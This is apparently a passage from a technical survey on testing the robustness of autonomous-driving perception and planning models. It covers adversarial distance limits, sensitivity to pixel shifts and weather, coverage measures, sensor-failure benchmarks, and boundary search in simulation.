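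Gilmer and colleagues proved that on this problem, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly −Φ⁻¹(μ) / √n for any model with a nonzero error rate μ in n dimensions. In 500 dimensions, this limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million. The limit is this small because nearly all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. A cap around the pole that holds just 1% of the surface therefore reaches almost to the equator, and nearly every point on the sphere is close to the cap. The limit does not apply to a model with no errors, and a simpler network designed for the task did reach zero errors with enough training data.

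Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, so the limit does not apply to them directly. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. An actual network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Errors did not have to be that close at that error rate, so a better network could have had them farther away.

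Even a perfect classifier can have a boundary near some images. If a photograph with a barely visible pedestrian is 0.2 away from one of an empty road, at least one of the two is within 0.1 of the boundary between them. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) derives limits on robustness that depend on how close the classes are. These limits apply even to classifiers with no ordinary test errors.

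A rival explanation places the cause in the training data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that images contain patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label. A network learns these patterns because they improve its accuracy, but a tiny change to the image can make them point to the wrong class.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then gave it that class as its new label. To a person, the images looked unchanged and the labels looked wrong. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right when they chose the new classes at random, and 43.7% when they always replaced a given class with the same wrong one. Guessing would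 score 10%. The 43.7% result is more convincing, because in that version a network that learned from the visible content of the training images would misclassify ordinary photographs, so it could have learned to classify them correctly only from the alterations.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes. Their account is compatible with the geometric one, since the noise formula relates distance to error rate without explaining why training puts the boundary where it does. If they are right, a backup perception model offers less protection than it seems to. Networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile patterns. An alteration that fools one often fools another, so a second model trained on the same recordings might miss the same pedestrian.

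### How a small change grows through the layers

A network processes an image in a series of layers, and a small change in the image can grow or shrink at each one. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent measures the average growth rate. Physicists use it to study chaotic systems such as turbulent fluids, and "finite-time" here refers to the network's fixed number of layers. For L layers,

λ = (1 / L) × ln(size of the change after L layers / size of the change in the image).

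The largest exponent is the growth rate in the direction where a change grows fastest. If a change doubles at each of 16 layers, it ends up 2^16 = 65,536 times larger, and λ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If it grows by 10% per layer, it ends up about 4.6 times larger, and if it shrinks by 10% per layer, less than a fifth of it remains.

In *Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents of Deep Neural Networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2024) calculated the largest exponent throughout the input space of small networks. In a problem with two input values, which they could plot as a flat map, high exponents formed ridges along the decision boundary. They also trained a network with 16 layers of 20 neurons on handwritten digits, and it made more errors on images with higher exponents. When they gradually changed a 9 towards a 4, the exponent started low, rose near the boundary and fell again on the other side.

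The ridges faded as the networks became wider. With enough neurons in each layer, sensitivity was about the same everywhere, although the networks still classified well. The width at which this happens increases steeply with the number of layers, so it is hard to predict whether a particular large network would have ridges. Storm and colleagues left transformers, a design common in newer vision models, to future work. They also did not test any driving models, so they have not shown that such a map would reveal the boundary of a self-driving car's perception model.

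Sensitivity can also give a quick estimate of the distance to the boundary. If the score for "pedestrian" is 3 points above the score for "background", and the most damaging change closes the gap by 10 points per unit of distance, the boundary should be about 0.3 units away. But this assumes that sensitivity stays constant. If it rises along the way, as it did between the 9 and the 4, the boundary is closer than the estimate.

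### Testing the inference on road conditions

The distance d is measured straight towards the boundary, and fog or a moving camera would change an image in that direction only by accident. For a change of a given size, d therefore overstates the risk. But changes on the road are often very large. If haze brightens every value of a full-HD image by 0.1, the image moves a distance of 249. If the boundary is flat and 0.23 away, the answer switches when as little as 1/1,070 of that movement is towards it. For a movement in a random direction, the share is typically about 1/2,500, which would not be enough. But haze does not move the image in a random direction, and a model that relies on brightness or contrast could be far more sensitive to it.

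Ford and colleagues found that a greater distance to the nearest error does not guarantee better performance in fog or low contrast. Adversarial training moved the errors of their CIFAR-10 network farther away, but its accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network, and it also did worse in simulated fog. Small accidental changes can also reduce accuracy. An ImageNet network was 57% accurate on very noisy photographs but only 10% after they were compressed into JPEG files, although people can hardly see the difference.

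How long a change lasts also matters. In the braking example at 15 m/s, the car hits the pedestrian only if the detector misses her in five frames in a row. If noise independently caused a miss in 1% of frames, the chance of missing her in all five would be 0.01^5, or one in ten billion. But haze or dirt on the lens stays the same from one frame to the next, so if it causes one miss, it may well cause all five.

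### Small shifts of the image

On the road, the image constantly shifts by a pixel or so. In a 1,920-pixel-wide image covering 60 degrees, a camera turn of about 1/32 of a degree causes a one-pixel shift.

Many networks respond to such shifts because of pooling, a step that shrinks an image by keeping one number from each small window. Suppose a row of pixels has the values 0, 0, 9, 9, 0, 0 and the network keeps the larger value of each pair, which gives 0, 9, 0. If the row moves one pixel to the right, it becomes 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 0, and the result is 0, 9, 9. The object has not changed, but it is now twice as wide in the next layer's input. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) traces a loss of accuracy after one-pixel shifts to this effect.

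*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found that a fixed one-pixel shift changed the answers of the networks of the time in about 30% of cases. In *Lost in Translation* (2024), Shifman and Weiss repeated the test with newer networks and more realistic shifts, in which one column of pixels leaves the image and a new one enters on the other side. They measured how often at least one of the possible one-pixel shifts changed the label. They also used each network's internal representation to find the most similar picture in a collection, and measured how often a shift changed the match.

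| Network | Accuracy | Images with a changed label | Images with a changed match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 77% | 14% | 54% |
| ConvNeXt-T (small) | 78% | 10% | 41% |
| ConvNeXt-L (large) | 83% | 6% | 34% |
| open-CLIP | 69% | 15% | 43% |
| DINOv2 | 84% | 7% | 38% |

The larger ConvNeXt was steadier than the smaller one. Extensive pretraining, in which a network first learns from a huge general collection of images, had mixed results. DINOv2 was fairly steady, but open-CLIP changed its labels slightly more often than the much older ResNet50. The changes in embeddings, the networks' internal representations of images, matter for cars whose planners use them as well as labels, although a changed match does not prove that the planned path would change.

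### Whether larger or pretrained models are less sensitive

Recent results are mixed on how a model's size affects its accuracy on shifted images. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), the largest image classifier compared, ViT-Base, lost more accuracy than two smaller published models when the image moved by whole pixels, but did better than both when it moved by a fraction of a pixel.

*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested vision-language models with simple questions about photographs. One model correctly answered "yes" when asked whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies, but "no" after the picture was shifted two pixels to the left. Shifts of up to 16 pixels changed the answer at least once for 24% of the images with the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, and for 17% with the 7-billion-parameter version. The figures were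 19% for GPT-4o and 17% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both commercial models since replaced by newer ones.

The larger Qwen model was steadier in this test, but Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit from size in *Same Answer, Different Representations*. They shifted, cropped, rotated and rescaled images or added misleading text, then counted the images for which at least one of these changes altered the answer.

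| Model family | Size (billions of parameters) | Accuracy | Images with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 2 → 4 | 62% → 65% | 38% → 48% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.5 → 7 | 33% → 56% | 20% → 26% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 → 12 | 47% → 53% | 47% → 67% |

Part of the increase comes from the misleading text, which larger models followed more often, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of shifts. The smallest LLaVA model's answers may also have been steady because the model was weak. Its accuracy was not far above guessing, and a model whose answers depend little on the image will rarely change them when the image changes. Neither study tested driving.

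For noise and blur, the evidence that size helps is stronger. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that can look for any object described in words, and measured what share of its normal score each detector kept on degraded images. This share correlated with model size at 0.68 for pixelation, 0.77 for motion blur and 0.78 for the distortion caused by hot air. Its correlation with the amount of pretraining data was much weaker, between 0.35 and 0.42.

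The larger detectors often also used a different type of network, so size is not the whole explanation. Among the largest image-processing networks, one with 303 million parameters was about as robust as one with 195 million. Pathak and colleagues calculated these correlations on everyday photographs, although they later used their findings to improve detection on driving images. They also found that detection worsened more for small objects than for large ones, which is a concern for detecting distant pedestrians.

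Design choices can also affect robustness. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) ranks 1,174 pretrained models by accuracy before and after adding noise. Models tended to move up the ranking if their first layer combined pixels over a larger area or if they used smaller input images. Smaller images have a drawback for driving, however, because a distant pedestrian then covers fewer pixels. Pretraining can also help. In *DINOv3* (2025), a large model that learned from images without human labels was the most robust to common kinds of image damage among the models compared.

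Vision models can have little protection against worst-case changes to an image. *Dithering Defense* (2026) reports attacks on three versions of DINOv2, with 21, 86 and 300 million parameters, on a task that involves finding matching photographs of buildings. Without a defence, all three scored below 1.6% under every attack. Because the attacks defeated all three models, they cannot show whether the largest withstands somewhat larger changes than the others. To find out, a tester would have to start with much smaller changes and record the size at which each model first fails.

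## Choosing driving conditions and measuring responses across them

To find out whether a car can drive in fog, an engineer has to choose a set of driving conditions, vary them and record where responses stop being acceptable. Measuring the distance from one photograph to the nearest error is not enough. The chosen conditions are the axes of the map, so the map will not show failures that depend on anything else.

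### Pixels, features and scene conditions

A map whose axes are pixel values has a place for every image the camera could record, but it doesn't help engineers plan tests. A full-HD image has more than six million values, and none of them stands for rain or a pedestrian. An engineer who found a failure at one point could not tell a test driver what weather to look for. Pixel values also leave out facts that the acceptability boundary depends on, such as the car's speed and the road's grip.

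The axes could instead be the model's internal features, the numbers its neurons output while it processes an image. Images that the model treats alike have similar features, so an image with unusual features is probably unlike the training data. But the features contain only what the model has detected. If it represents a pedestrian in dark clothing exactly as it represents an empty road, both images fall on the same point, and the map cannot show that the model missed the pedestrian. Retraining the model also changes its features, so engineers would have to redraw the map each time.

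Scene conditions such as rain, light, distance and clothing are easy for people to understand. Engineers write the ODD in these terms, and a test team can record them in the field. But a single combination, such as "night, light rain, a pedestrian in a dark coat at 40 metres", fits millions of different images, and a detector may find the pedestrian in some and miss her in others. A map of these conditions therefore holds a success rate for each combination rather than a single pass or fail result.

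Engineers also have to vary the conditions together, because their effects combine. Fog lowers the contrast between an object and its background, and the loss grows with distance. If visibility V is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, an object at distance d keeps 0.05^(d/V) of its contrast. With 500 metres of visibility, a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps 74% of her contrast. With 100 metres of visibility, she keeps 22% at the same distance and 47% at 25 metres. The acceptable amount of fog therefore depends on her distance and on her coat, which sets her contrast in clear air.

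### How many tests a grid needs

Ten conditions with five values each give 5^10 = 9,765,625 combinations. At one minute per simulated test, running them all once would take more than 18 years. Estimating success rates would take even longer, because each combination needs many images.

Testing only near the boundary takes fewer tests, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Suppose the map has two conditions, fog and distance, with ten steps each. At each fog density, the detector works up to some maximum distance, so the boundary crosses about 10 of the 100 cells. Adding light as a third condition gives 100 combinations of fog and light, each with its own maximum distance, so the boundary crosses about 100 of the 1,000 cells. With d conditions at ten steps each, the boundary crosses roughly 10^(d−1) of the 10^d cells. For ten conditions, that is about a billion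 cells out of ten billion.

An engineer can locate each crossing with about four tests by repeatedly halving the range of distances, but only if the response changes just once over that range. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found cases in which it changed several times. They simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph and ran five object detectors on its camera images. Their main grid had three values each for cloud, rain, fog, the sun's height and the sun's direction, and four levels of obstruction, for a total of 3^5 × 4 = 972 scenarios. A scenario passed only if the detectors' average confidence reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road, and did not fall below 0.75 afterwards.

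In one clear-day scenario, a parked ambulance partly hid the sign. Average confidence was close to zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only about 13.5 metres from the sign. With the same ambulance on a rainy night, average confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell to 0.55 at 13.55 metres and passed 0.75 about a metre closer. In harsher tests with heavy rain, fog and a tree in front of the sign, confidence passed 0.75 at 19.55 metres, dropped well below it and did not return above it for good until about 8 metres. An engineer who tested that scene at 19.55 metres and assumed that every shorter distance was easier would have drawn the boundary in the wrong place.

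The first two scenarios also suggest that the ambulance mattered more than rain and darkness. The ambulance moved the point of reliable detection by at least 12 metres, while rain and darkness together moved it by about a metre. A grid that varied only weather conditions would have missed the larger effect.

However, the grid is too lenient for rain, because Vassilev and colleagues used the dry stopping distance in every scenario, although their own formula gives 50.72 metres for a wet road at the same speed. In some rainy scenarios that passed, the car could therefore still stop beyond the sign. Their detectors were also trained on everyday photographs rather than driving scenes, and the team made only limited checks with a real vehicle.

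### Covering every pair of conditions

Nobody can run the full grid, so testers look for a small set of tests that still includes most of the dangerous combinations. In *Assured Autonomy*, Kuhn argues from accident reports that failures often need only two or three conditions at once. According to one report, the cause was a white truck against a bright sky. According to another, sensors missed signs, lane markings and pedestrians because of rain, the direction of the sun and the changing angle of the car.

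If two conditions are enough to cause most failures, a test set should include every combination of values for each pair of conditions. Ten conditions with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125. Each test covers 45 of these, one per pair, so covering them all takes at least 1,125 / 45 = 25 tests. For triples, there are 120 × 125 = 15,000 combinations and each test covers 120, so it takes at least 125 tests. The real minimums are higher, because with five values per condition, 25 and 125 tests are enough for at most six conditions. They are still tiny compared with the 9.8 million tests needed to cover every combination of all ten conditions.

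Combinatorial coverage is the share of such combinations that a test set contains. Kuhn, who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calculates it for four tests with four yes-or-no conditions. With road conditions as labels, his example looks like this:

| Test | Time | Road | Clothing | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | dry | light | near |
| 2 | day | wet | dark | near |
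| 3 | night | dry | light | far |
| 4 | day | wet | dark | far |

The six pairs of conditions have four combinations each, or 24 in total. The four tests cover 19 of them (79%). The missing five are night with a wet road, night with dark clothing, night with a near pedestrian, a dry road with dark clothing, and a wet road with light clothing. Although the tests include both values of every condition, none of them includes a pedestrian in dark clothes at night.

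Kuhn also gives an example in which coverage matched a model's failures. The task was to decide whether a satellite image contained an aeroplane. A model trained on 21,151 images from Southern California performed worse on images from Northern California, but a model trained on 10,849 northern images, about half as many, did not get worse on southern ones. The researchers described each image by 12 features, each with three possible values, and compared which pairs of values occurred in the two collections. Of the pairs in the northern images, 12% were missing from the southern ones, while only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the northern images. This difference is consistent with the direction of the drop, but it is a single case and the explanation came after the result.

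Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, applied a similar measure to driving. They used coverage of scene labels, along with added noise and other methods, to extend a test set for recognising stop signs. The component did worse on the extended set, which they take as a sign that the new images exposed weaknesses. But their process favours images that lower the score, so a lower score was to be expected. They also found that the measure can suggest scenes that hardly ever occur, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow, which someone has to remove by hand.

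High pairwise coverage can also be misleading. A single image of a pedestrian in dark clothes at night covers the pair of dark clothes and night, even if she is standing five metres away under a street lamp. A failure may also occur only when three conditions combine. For three conditions with five values each, 25 tests can cover every pair of values but at most 25 of the 125 possible triples, which leaves out 80% of them.

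### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage applies the same idea to the model's internal features. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test image. If a network has 1,000 neurons and the tests push 820 of them over the threshold, the coverage is 82%. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage to replace code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests have run. Code coverage means little for a neural network, because almost every image passes through the same code. *DeepXplore* found that neuron coverage was much better than code coverage at distinguishing thorough tests from superficial ones. But outperforming such a weak measure doesn't prove that tests with higher neuron coverage find more errors.

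Later research mostly suggests that coverage does not reliably indicate how many faults a test set will reveal. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared seven coverage measures with the number of faults that different sets of images revealed, and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers on the subject and cites research that found no significant correlation between coverage based on neuron outputs and error rates on natural images. Tests with high coverage had found many errors mainly because their makers had altered the images adversarially.

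In several of the comparisons that Guo and colleagues describe, surprise coverage did better than the simpler neuron measures because it tended to rise with the share of errors in a test set, while they did not. Surprise coverage is calculated by measuring how far the model's internal response to each test image lies from its responses to the training images, then finding how much of the range of distances the test images cover.

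*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposes a newer measure based on how much the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together, and reports that it correlates strongly with a test set's ability to reveal faults. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that the measure can fall when testers add tests. If a neuron outputs 10 for one image and −10 for another, the variance is 100. Adding two images that give 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

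The score's inventors proposed ignoring any test that would lower it. Kim and colleagues reply that the result then depends on the order of the tests. The final score is 62.5 if the images that give 5 and −5 come first and 100 if they come last. In their experiments, the order changed the score by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

Neither combinatorial coverage nor neuron coverage has been shown to predict failures on the road, but a gap in combinatorial coverage is more useful because it identifies what the test team needs to record, such as pedestrians in dark clothes at night. If the gap is a neuron that has never exceeded its threshold, the team doesn't know what to record.

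### Conditions missing from the list

Even 100% coverage includes only the conditions that someone has listed. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman illustrates this with a chart in which each dot is one piece of training data. The dots form two clusters, one from dry days and one from wet days. Point A lies between them and could represent a damp road after the rain has stopped. With no training data there, the system might treat the road as dry or as wet, more or less arbitrarily. Point B lies far from both clusters and could represent a frozen or flooded road, for which the training data give no guidance.

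A tester can miss point A even when road wetness is on the list of conditions. If the only values are "dry" and "wet", both can produce good results while damp roads cause failures. Testing more levels of wetness would fill that gap, but it would not help with a condition missing from the list, such as oil on a dry road, which Koopman mentions as a real but rare cause of slipperiness.

Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data apparently lacked scenes with rain or construction zones, where people wear yellow raincoats and safety vests. Koopman suggests that such a system could learn to classify anything yellow as a road sign. He gives no figures, but a made-up example shows how this failure would affect a map without an axis for clothing.

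Suppose a detector finds 20% of pedestrians wearing yellow and 95% of those wearing other colours. On dry days, one pedestrian in 50 wears yellow, so the overall rate is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 20% = 93.5%. That looks good on the map, so nobody investigates. In rain, one in ten wears yellow, and the rate falls to 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%. On the map, this looks like a problem with rain. The team might respond by adding rainy images of people in dark coats to the training data, which would do little to help the detector find people in yellow.

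The team could find the missing axis by looking at the pedestrians the detector missed within a single cell. If most of those missed in rain wore yellow, clothing colour belongs on the list of conditions. Adding it as a yes-or-no condition (yellow or not) doubles the number of cells in the full grid but adds few tests to a plan that covers every pair of condition values.

Ordinary things can also be dangerous in a combination that nobody thought to list. Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a sign, so a checklist of objects would not distinguish them. But the car should stop for the pedestrian to cross and then drive on, whereas with the construction worker it should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

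Koopman believes that the list of conditions can never be complete, because the world contains practically unlimited rare situations and keeps changing. This is a good reason to add automated search, which can find failures nobody predicted, and to weight each condition by how often it occurs. The list is still worth keeping, since a team that had included clothing colour would have found the yellow problem with a few dozen images.

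### Detectors trained by day and tested at night

Mahin, Das and colleagues measured how well detectors perform in conditions missing entirely from their training data. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), they trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, an American collection of driving recordings, then tested them on images of fog, rain, snow and night from ACDC, a Swiss collection. They scored the detectors by average precision, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people.

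The detectors' scores were 0 to 3% lower in fog than on clear American daytime images, 16 to 24% lower in snow, 19 to 35% lower in rain and 50 to 63% lower at night. A detector called DETR had the largest drop, 62.9% at night. It also had the lowest score on the clear daytime images, 28 out of 100, while the others scored between 56 and 68.

The night figures depend heavily on a few large vehicles. The results for YOLOv8m, a more typical detector, show this.

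| Class | Objects in the night images | Score on clear days | Score at night | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2,000 | 82.3 | 63.9 | 22% |
| Person | 829 | 62.7 | 40.6 | 35% |
| Bus | 57 | 60.4 | 14.1 | 77% |
| Truck | 22 | 62.6 | 8.0 | 87% |

The average weights the four classes equally, so 79 buses and trucks make up half of it. The detector's score falls by 53% across all four classes, but by 28% for cars and people alone. That smaller loss is still serious, especially for people. YOLOv8m found 54% of them on clear days and 32% at night, while the share of its "person" boxes that were correct rose slightly, from 74% to 78%. Most of the additional errors were therefore misses, which give the rest of the car no sign that anything is wrong.

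The night images differed from the training images in country and camera as well as in lighting. Mahin and colleagues did not test the detectors on clear daytime images from the Swiss collection, which would have isolated the effect of darkness. The fog images involved the same change of country and camera, and scores on them barely fell, which is some evidence that this change alone had little effect. But the fog images may have shown easier scenes. All five detectors did better on buses in fog than in clear weather, though the fog images contained only 23 buses.

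The experiment is also weak evidence about a commercial system, which would normally train on night images. The experiment's result is closer to Koopman's point B, a condition far outside the training data. To find the boundary for a particular car, engineers would have to record the same roads by day and by night with that car's own cameras.

### Sensor failure and simulated weather

Real bad weather is slow to collect and impossible to repeat exactly, so many benchmarks add it to clear recordings by computer. They can also switch off a sensor. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, did both with detectors that merge camera and lidar data into a single view of the road from above. One of them, BEVFusion-MIT, had these average precision scores before and after they modified it:

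| Sensors | Original | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| All working | 66.9 | 68.3 |
| All six cameras lost | 56.2 | 63.6 |
| Lidar reduced to 4 beams | 41.2 | 46.9 |
| Lidar with a limited field of view | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| Lidar lost | 0.0 | 32.8 |

Without lidar, the original combined detector found essentially nothing, although all six cameras still worked. A camera-only detector scored 32.6, so the images contained enough information to find many objects. The combined detector had learned to rely on lidar and could not fall back on the cameras, which shows that a second sensor is not automatically a backup.

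Zhang and colleagues fixed this by adding a path through the network that does not need lidar and by removing one sensor at random in half the training examples. Random removal alone was much less effective. It raised the score without lidar only to 12.1 and lowered the score with all sensors working to 56.1.

They also tested five levels of simulated weather. The original BEVFusion-MIT scored as follows:

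| Level | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 59.4 |
| 2 | 64.3 | 62.9 | 48.8 |
| 3 | 62.0 | 57.4 | 28.1 |
| 4 | 57.9 | 48.5 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 37.4 | 0.5 |

In fog the score falls gradually, but in snow it drops sharply after level 2. A tester who measured only the first two levels of snow and assumed a constant decline would predict 27.6 at level 4, about four times the actual score. Engineers can start with widely spaced values to run fewer tests, but they need closer ones wherever the score changes quickly.

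The levels do not correspond to any measured amount of snow. The simulation disturbs the images, removes lidar points and adds false ones, in numbers its designers chose. Even at level 1, DETR3D, a camera-only detector, lost 67% of its score, while the detectors in Mahin and colleagues' study lost at most 24% in real snow. The detectors and scoring methods differ, so the gap does not measure the simulation's error, but it is a reason not to treat level 1 as light snow. In simulated night, DETR3D lost between 37% and 94% depending on the level, and the benchmark does not establish which level matches an unlit road. Before using such results to set the limits of an ODD, engineers should record data in real weather and find the simulated level at which their detector performs equally badly.

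Language-based models that output a path sometimes produce no usable one, and if testers leave those cases out, the average omits the worst failures. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark with six kinds of simulated sensor damage at three levels, and it penalizes missing answers. The score is the path error on damaged input divided by the error on clean input, multiplied by one plus the share of unusable answers. A model whose error doubles and which fails to answer in 10% of cases scores 2 × 1.1 = 2.2. That penalty is mild for a car that has no path to follow in one case out of ten, so testers should also report the share of missing answers separately.

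### Paths that move while the average stays still

A nearly constant average can also hide large changes in single scenes. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters from the chipmaker NVIDIA, where both researchers work. The model takes images from several cameras and outputs a short written explanation and a path of 64 waypoints, spaced a tenth of a second apart. They ran it on 1,996 recorded scenes, first with the original images and then with eight perturbations. They measured each path's average distance from the one the recorded car took, and how far it had moved from the model's path for the original images.

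| Perturbation | Change in mean error | Explanations that changed | Paths that moved by more than 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 10 | +0.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Light fog | +0.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Brighter | +0.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Heavy fog | +0.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Noise, σ = 30 | +0.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Darker | +0.05 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Noise, σ = 50 | +0.15 m | 45.4% | 61.0% |
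| Noise, σ = 70 | +0.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

The mean error on clean images was 2.00 metres. The mildest noise, typical of an ordinary camera sensor, raised the mean error by one centimetre, a difference well within chance, but the same noise moved 18.8% of the paths by more than 5 metres. The mean can stay almost the same because some paths move closer to the recorded one and others move away. For example, if one path's error falls from 2.0 to 1.4 metres and another's rises from 2.0 to 2.6, their mean error is still 2.0 metres.

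However, the 5-metre threshold is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts of all 64 waypoints, not a distance on the road. If every waypoint shifts equally, each moves 5 / √64 ≈ 0.6 metres. If the two paths start together and drift steadily apart, they are about 1.1 metres apart after 6.4 seconds. A gap of that size could matter beside a cyclist but might be harmless on an empty road. Priyadershi and Frtunikj say shifts above this threshold are enough to leave several lanes at highway speed, but that is true only of shifts far above it.

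It is also uncertain how much of the movement the noise caused. Alpamayo R1 chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same image. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed, the number that determines these random choices, to the same value before every clean or perturbed run. This makes the results repeatable, but it does not remove the effect of chance. Suppose the model assigns "slow down" and "keep lane" a probability of 50% each. A tiny change in the image that shifts these probabilities to 49% and 51% can switch the choice, and the rest of the explanation and the path may then change too. A different seed could have caused the same switch without any noise in the image.

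Priyadershi and Frtunikj report no test in which only the seed changed, so it is unclear whether 18.8% is far above the model's normal variation or close to it. Even the mean errors may be less certain than they look. For noise of σ = 30, the main results give a mean error of 2.07 metres, but a comparison later in the paper gives 1.97 metres for the same model with its explanations switched on. That 0.10-metre difference is larger than the effect of six of the eight perturbations.

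The written explanations helped identify which paths had moved. On the same 64-waypoint scale, the path moved by 4.1 metres on average when the explanation stayed the same, word for word, and by 21.8 metres, or about 2.7 metres per waypoint, when it changed. In one case, "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" became an instruction to keep the lane because nothing needed attention. Under the mildest noise, the explanation changed for 79% of the paths that moved by more than 5 metres and for 4% of the others. Under the heaviest noise, it changed for 63% of the paths that moved by more than 5 metres and for 27% of the others.

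This alarm works only in a laboratory, because it compares the explanations for a damaged image and the clean version of the same image. A car driving in fog has only the foggy image. The link between the explanation and the path also doesn't prove that the explanation controls the path, since a single random choice or misread object could change both.

The tests added artificial fog and noise to each frame independently, and the model's path never affected what it saw next. The results still support reporting the share of paths that moved alongside the mean error. For a planner with random outputs, engineers should first run the clean images with many seeds and record how often the path moves that much. If 17% of paths move on clean images, a figure of 18.8% with fog or noise shows almost no effect, whereas the same figure would show a large effect if only 2% moved on clean images.

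Researchers can then look more closely at the scenes where the path moved. With noise of σ = 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, one path might shift by 0.1 metres at each step, while another might stay still up to σ = 6 and then shift by 2 metres at σ = 8. Only the second is a chaotic response, and the boundary in that scene may well lie between 6 and 8.

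## Searching simulations for cases on the boundary

A grid of tests shows roughly where a car's responses stop being acceptable. To locate the boundary more exactly, engineers use a search, which uses the results of earlier simulated drives to choose the next ones. The most useful result is a pair of similar inputs, one that the car handles acceptably and one that it does not. A single failure may lie far from the boundary. If a car crashes in fog so thick that nobody could see past the bonnet, the engineer learns little about how much fog it can handle. If the car stops for a pedestrian at 62 metres of visibility but hits her at 60, the boundary lies between those two distances.

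### Bisection along one condition

Bisection, which can locate a crossing on a grid by repeated halving, also finds such pairs. Suppose the car passes at 200 metres of visibility and fails at 20. The engineer tests the midpoint, 110 metres, keeps the half whose ends have different results, and repeats the process on that half. Eight tests shrink the range from 180 metres to 180 / 2^8 ≈ 0.7 metres.

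As in the stop-sign tests, responses can switch more than once along a range, but bisection finds only one switch. Suppose the car slows down only when visibility falls below 120 metres. Between 140 and 120 metres, it still drives at full speed and detects the pedestrian too late. Between 120 and 60, it drives slowly enough to stop, and below 60 it fails again. Bisection tests 110 metres (pass), 65 (pass) and 42.5 (fail), then closes in on 60. The engineer concludes that the car can handle any visibility above 60 metres and misses the failures between 120 and 140.

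Whole driving systems can behave this way too. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) tabulates an autopilot's test verdicts for combinations of two distances. With one distance fixed at 60, the autopilot received one verdict when the other distance was 40 to 55, a different verdict at 60 to 70, and the first verdict again from 75 upwards. An engineer who tested only 55 and 75 would have seen the same verdict twice and had no reason to test the values between them.

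A coarse sweep before the bisection reduces this risk. In the fog example, testing every 10 metres takes 17 more tests and finds any band of failures at least 10 metres wide, though it can miss narrower ones. The engineer can then bisect each switch separately.

### Evolving pairs of roads

Bisection varies only one condition, but a road can bend in many ways. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) presents DeepJanus, a tool that searches for boundary pairs among whole roads. Riccio and Tonella used it on a network that must steer a simulated car within its lane using camera images.

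DeepJanus represents a road as a short list of control points and draws a smooth centre line from them, which the simulator turns into a two-lane road. Moving a control point produces a slightly different road that still looks like a road, whereas changing random pixels would only produce a noisy picture. The tool rejects roads that cross themselves or leave a fixed square. It treats images of handwritten digits similarly, tracing the strokes as curves and moving the points that shape them.

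The search starts from 12 roads on which the car stays in its lane. DeepJanus pairs each road with a copy in which it has moved a control point. In each of 100 generations, it alters one road in each selected pair, simulates the drives and gives every pair two scores.

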